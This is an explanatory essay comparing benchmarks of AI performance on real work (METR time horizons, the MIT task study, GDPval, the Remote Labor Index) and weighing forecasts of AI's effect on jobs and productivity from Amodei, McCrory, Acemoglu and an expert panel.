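However, equal proportional increases in the time horizon don't always represent equal progress. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, found that tasks barely get harder for AI as the time they take humans rises from 2 to 30 minutes. Going from a 3-minute horizon to a 30-minute one was therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours.

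Forecasters have found it hard to judge the pace. In *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*, Cotra (2026), who now works at METR, describes predicting in January 24 hours by the end of the year, with a range of 15 to 40. By March, Cotra thought the software forecasts were much too conservative. November's 27 hours is close to the January prediction, although it comes from different tasks.

### From checkable tasks to judgement

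Most of METR's tasks are in software, machine learning and cybersecurity, where developers can train models by rewarding them for answers that a computer can verify. Epoch AI found that the recent acceleration in AI progress is concentrated in programming and mathematics, and warned that progress may not have sped up as much on tasks whose answers are harder to check.

METR's November update included some of these harder-to-check tasks. METR asked models to design new tests of AI, and its staff judged none of the designs useful, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). Models also did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. These are only two kinds of task, but they resemble an analyst's work of deciding what to study and judging whether an argument holds.

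AI also performs worse inside AI companies than METR's time horizons imply. In October, OpenAI's agents completed fewer than half of two-to-four-hour research tasks unaided. Naam (2026), in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, calculates that the 80%-success horizons implied by METR's tests are 33 times as long as those inside OpenAI and 41 times as long as those inside Google.

The direction of that gap is more convincing than its size. Naam didn't have METR measurements for every model, so he converted scores on a general index of AI capability into horizons. Real research also includes tasks that nobody could complete. If those make up 10% of the total, an agent has to complete 89% of the rest to reach 80% overall, which makes its 80% horizon look very short.

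METR says that even an 8-hour horizon wouldn't let AI automate all jobs, because most jobs involve other people and goals that no computer can score. Transformer's *Against the METR graph* observes that people who share METR's chart nevertheless often imply that AI may soon replace a large proportion of knowledge workers.

### A crashing wave or a rising tide

Mertens, Kuzee and colleagues (2026) at MIT FutureTech tested a much wider range of work in *Crashing Waves vs. Rising Tides*. They started with 6,648 O\*NET tasks that involve text and on which AI could plausibly save at least 10% of the time. They turned these into about 12,000 specific assignments and gave each assignment to five language models from a set of 41. People with experience of the work rated the answers from 1 to 9, judging how a manager would see them. A score of 7 or more meant the manager could use the answer without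 edits.

Across all models, 60% of answers were at least minimally sufficient, 49.7% matched an average worker and 27% exceeded one. Success fell only gradually as tasks got longer. Each tenfold increase in the time a person would need lowered the log-odds of success (the logarithm of the ratio of successes to failures) by 0.27, a quarter of the 1.08 drop that Mertens and colleagues found when they analysed METR's earlier data.

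The table applies both slopes to an illustrative model that succeeds at 60% of 1.5-hour tasks.

| Time by hand | Success with the MIT slope | Success with the METR slope |
|---|---|---|
| 9 minutes | 66% | 82% |
| 1.5 hours | 60% | 60% |
| 15 hours | 53% | 34% |

Suppose a model released a year later does 15-hour tasks as well as its predecessor did 1.5-hour ones, which is the current pace by METR's measure. With the METR slope, the success rate on 15-hour tasks rises from 34% to 60%. With the MIT slope, it rises from 53% to 60%. The horizon grows tenfold in both cases, but a worker with 15-hour tasks would notice a much bigger change with the METR slope.

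Mertens and colleagues call the steep pattern a "crashing wave", because AI quickly goes from failing at a group of tasks to succeeding at them. They call the gentle pattern a "rising tide", because AI improves at short and long tasks together. This gives workers longer to adapt but leaves them fewer safe tasks to move to. An analyst who moves from short reports to long ones gets little protection if AI is improving at both.

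The two patterns also explain how horizons can double quickly while reliability improves slowly. In the MIT data, the length of tasks models could do at a given success rate doubled every 2.7 months, even faster than METR's latest figure. But success rates rose by only 8 to 10 percentage points a year, and failure rates took 2.2 to 2.8 years to halve. At an 80% success rate, task length never exceeded about five minutes through the third quarter of 2025, when the study ended.

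Particular jobs can change suddenly even if AI's average success rate rises gradually. Among tasks of a given length, GPT-5 always completed some and never completed others, so a new model may start to reliably complete a task that GPT-5 never did, while the average hardly moves. Someone whose job depends on that task would still experience a sudden change. Firms may also reorganise abruptly once AI can carry out a chain of steps reliably enough to need only one check.

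### Why the two slopes differ

Mertens and colleagues rule out several explanations for why the MIT curve is flatter than METR's. METR's data include tasks that take only seconds, but without the shortest ones the slope is still 0.99. Errors in the workers' estimates of task length would flatten the MIT curve, but they would explain the whole difference only if the typical estimate were wrong by a factor of 5.5. Individual models also have gentle slopes, so the result doesn't come from mixing strong and weak models.

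The MIT researchers think the main reason may be that METR uses fairly deterministic software and research tasks, while theirs are more open-ended. But subject matter alone can't explain the difference, because computer and mathematical occupations in the MIT study had a slope of only 0.29.

The form of the test probably matters more. Every MIT assignment came with all the information needed, and the models had to answer in no more than 700 words. A study of overtime may take an analyst two days because the data are scattered across departments. Once someone has put the data in the prompt, much of that work is already done. The MIT team argues that the word limit would hurt long tasks most, which would make the curve steeper, but supplying the context would make it flatter.

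The two studies also score work differently. METR gives no credit to a program that fails one of its tests, whereas an experienced worker grading for the MIT study may accept a plausible report that contains a wrong figure. The MIT study is therefore good evidence that AI can write acceptable text for a very wide range of jobs, but weaker evidence that it can carry out long projects.

Mertens and colleagues project that if progress continues at the same pace, AI will produce minimally sufficient answers to most of these text tasks 88% to 97% of the time by 2030. They regard this as an upper bound because growth in computing power may slow. At a 95% success rate, someone would still have to find and fix one answer in twenty.

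### Tests built from paid work

Other tests use work that someone was paid to do, or tasks modelled closely on it. For OpenAI's GDPval, published in 2025, professionals from 44 occupations wrote assignments based on their own work. Experts then compared the AI's work with a human professional's without knowing which was which. The best model at launch won or tied 47.6% of the comparisons, and OpenAI's GPT-5.4 reached 83% in March 2026.

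The Remote Labor Index, which the Center for AI Safety and Scale AI released a month after GDPval, gave agents 240 freelance projects in fields such as architecture, video and game development. Judges found that a reasonable client would accept the best agent's work on 2.5% of the projects. This score is more than a year old and is a poor guide to today's agents, but it shows how much the choice of test matters, since the best GDPval score that autumn was nearly twenty times as high.

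GDPval supplies a clear brief and the files to work from, and asks for one finished product, so the analyst doesn't have to find out what the director wants or respond to objections. The Remote Labor Index covers whole projects but leaves out those that require talking with the client or working in a team. Neither test measures the effort of coordinating with colleagues, which kept meetings from getting shorter in the Copilot experiment.

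*How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026) reports a newer trial of six models, including the two that lead Epoch AI's index of general capability, on Epoch's own tasks. None met the standard Epoch expects of its employees. One research organisation can't represent office work in general, and a draft below that standard may still save time. But the result makes it hard to blame AI's difficulty with real work only on old models.

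### Amodei and McCrory

In May 2025, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, said that within one to five years AI could do away with half of the office jobs open to beginners and raise the unemployment rate to between 10% and 20%. A rate of 10% would be two and a half times the US rate in November 2026. In January 2026, according to Lichtenberg, Amodei described AI as a "general labor substitute for humans". If that is right, moving to new tasks won't protect displaced workers for long, because AI will soon learn those too.

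In May 2026, Amodei suggested that if AI automates 90% of a job, people will spend all their time on the remaining 10% and become about ten times as productive. Employment would then hold up only if customers bought ten times as much. But a month later, he said lasting job loss might be intrinsic to the technology.

His colleague Peter McCrory expects much less change in the near term. In July 2026 he wrote that he didn't expect AI to noticeably raise unemployment within a year. His main reason is that AI's abilities are "stubbornly jagged". There is no occupation in O\*NET for which Claude handles every task, and complex work still needs people to direct the AI and catch its mistakes.

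This is a good argument against whole occupations disappearing soon, but a firm can cut jobs without fully automating any of them. McCrory's forecast therefore also depends on slow adoption, growing demand, or firms keeping workers they no longer need.

He allows for one exception, that AI might begin to automate innovation itself. *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (Mowshowitz, 2026) reports that METR has since assessed AI research at Anthropic and found capabilities advancing about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025, with a range of 1.3 to 3 times, and that METR attributed most of the acceleration to AI. Faster research would make AI capable of complex work sooner, but wouldn't by itself make an insurer reorganise its claims department.

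### Acemoglu's multiplication

Daron Acemoglu reached a far smaller estimate in *The Simple Macroeconomics of AI* (2024). He multiplied three numbers to get the gain in total factor productivity, the output an economy gets from a given amount of labour and capital, over ten years:

0.199 × 0.23 × 0.144 = 0.0066, or 0.66%

Acemoglu's first number is the share of work exposed to AI, weighted by pay, which he based on the scores by Eloundou and colleagues. The second is the share of exposed work that firms would find profitable to automate within the decade. The third is the cost saving on that work. Acemoglu assumed that AI saves 27% of labour costs, the average of the results from Noy and Zhang's writing trial and the customer-support study. Because labour makes up a little over half of total costs, the saving on total costs is a little over half of that 27%.

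The 23% is the most doubtful number. It comes from research on computer vision, where a firm often has to pay for a system built for its own premises. An office worker can start using a chatbot right away. If firms found all the exposed work worth automating, the gain would be 2.9%. If AI also saved 50% of labour costs, the gain would be 5.3%.

American workers' reports already suggest a larger effect than Acemoglu's estimate. They reported saving 2.2% of their hours in the second quarter of 2026. If all that time went into extra output, productivity would rise by about 1.2%, almost twice his ten-year total. The real gain may be much smaller, because workers don't turn every saved hour into output. Acemoglu's formula also leaves out new products and scientific discoveries, which could matter more than cheaper office tasks.

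### What a panel of experts expected

The Forecasting Research Institute's Longitudinal Expert AI Panel regularly surveys several hundred AI researchers, economists and other specialists. In 2025 the panel's median forecast was that generative AI would assist with 18% of US working hours in 2030, up from about 4% in November 2024. By the second quarter of 2026 the share was 6.3%. To reach 18% by the end of 2030, it would have to grow more than one and a half times as fast, in percentage points per year, as it has since November 2024.

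If workers still saved 0.344 hours for each hour of AI use, using AI for 18% of working hours would save 6.2% of all working hours, or about two and a half hours in a 40-hour week. That would be nearly three times the current saving.

The forecasts differ mainly in which step between a better model and a lost job they expect to be slow:

| Forecast | What it treats as fast or slow | What would count against it |
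|---|---|---|
| Amodei, May 2025 | Capability and replacement of workers are both fast | Unemployment stays well below 10% until mid-2030, although AI can do most entry-level office tasks |
| McCrory, July 2026 | The hardest tasks in each job stay with people, at least for now | By July 2027, unemployment rises clearly among workers exposed to AI compared with others |
| Acemoglu, 2024 | Profitable adoption is slow and savings per task are modest | AI raises measured productivity by well over 0.66% before 2034 |
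| Expert panel, 2025 | Adoption grows quickly, but most hours remain unassisted in 2030 | The share of assisted hours stalls below 10%, or passes 18% well before 2030 |

McCrory's forecast can be checked first, in July 2027. Low unemployment then would support his forecast but wouldn't refute Amodei's, because almost three years of Amodei's five-year period would remain. A sharp rise in unemployment wouldn't settle the question by itself either, because a recession could cause one.
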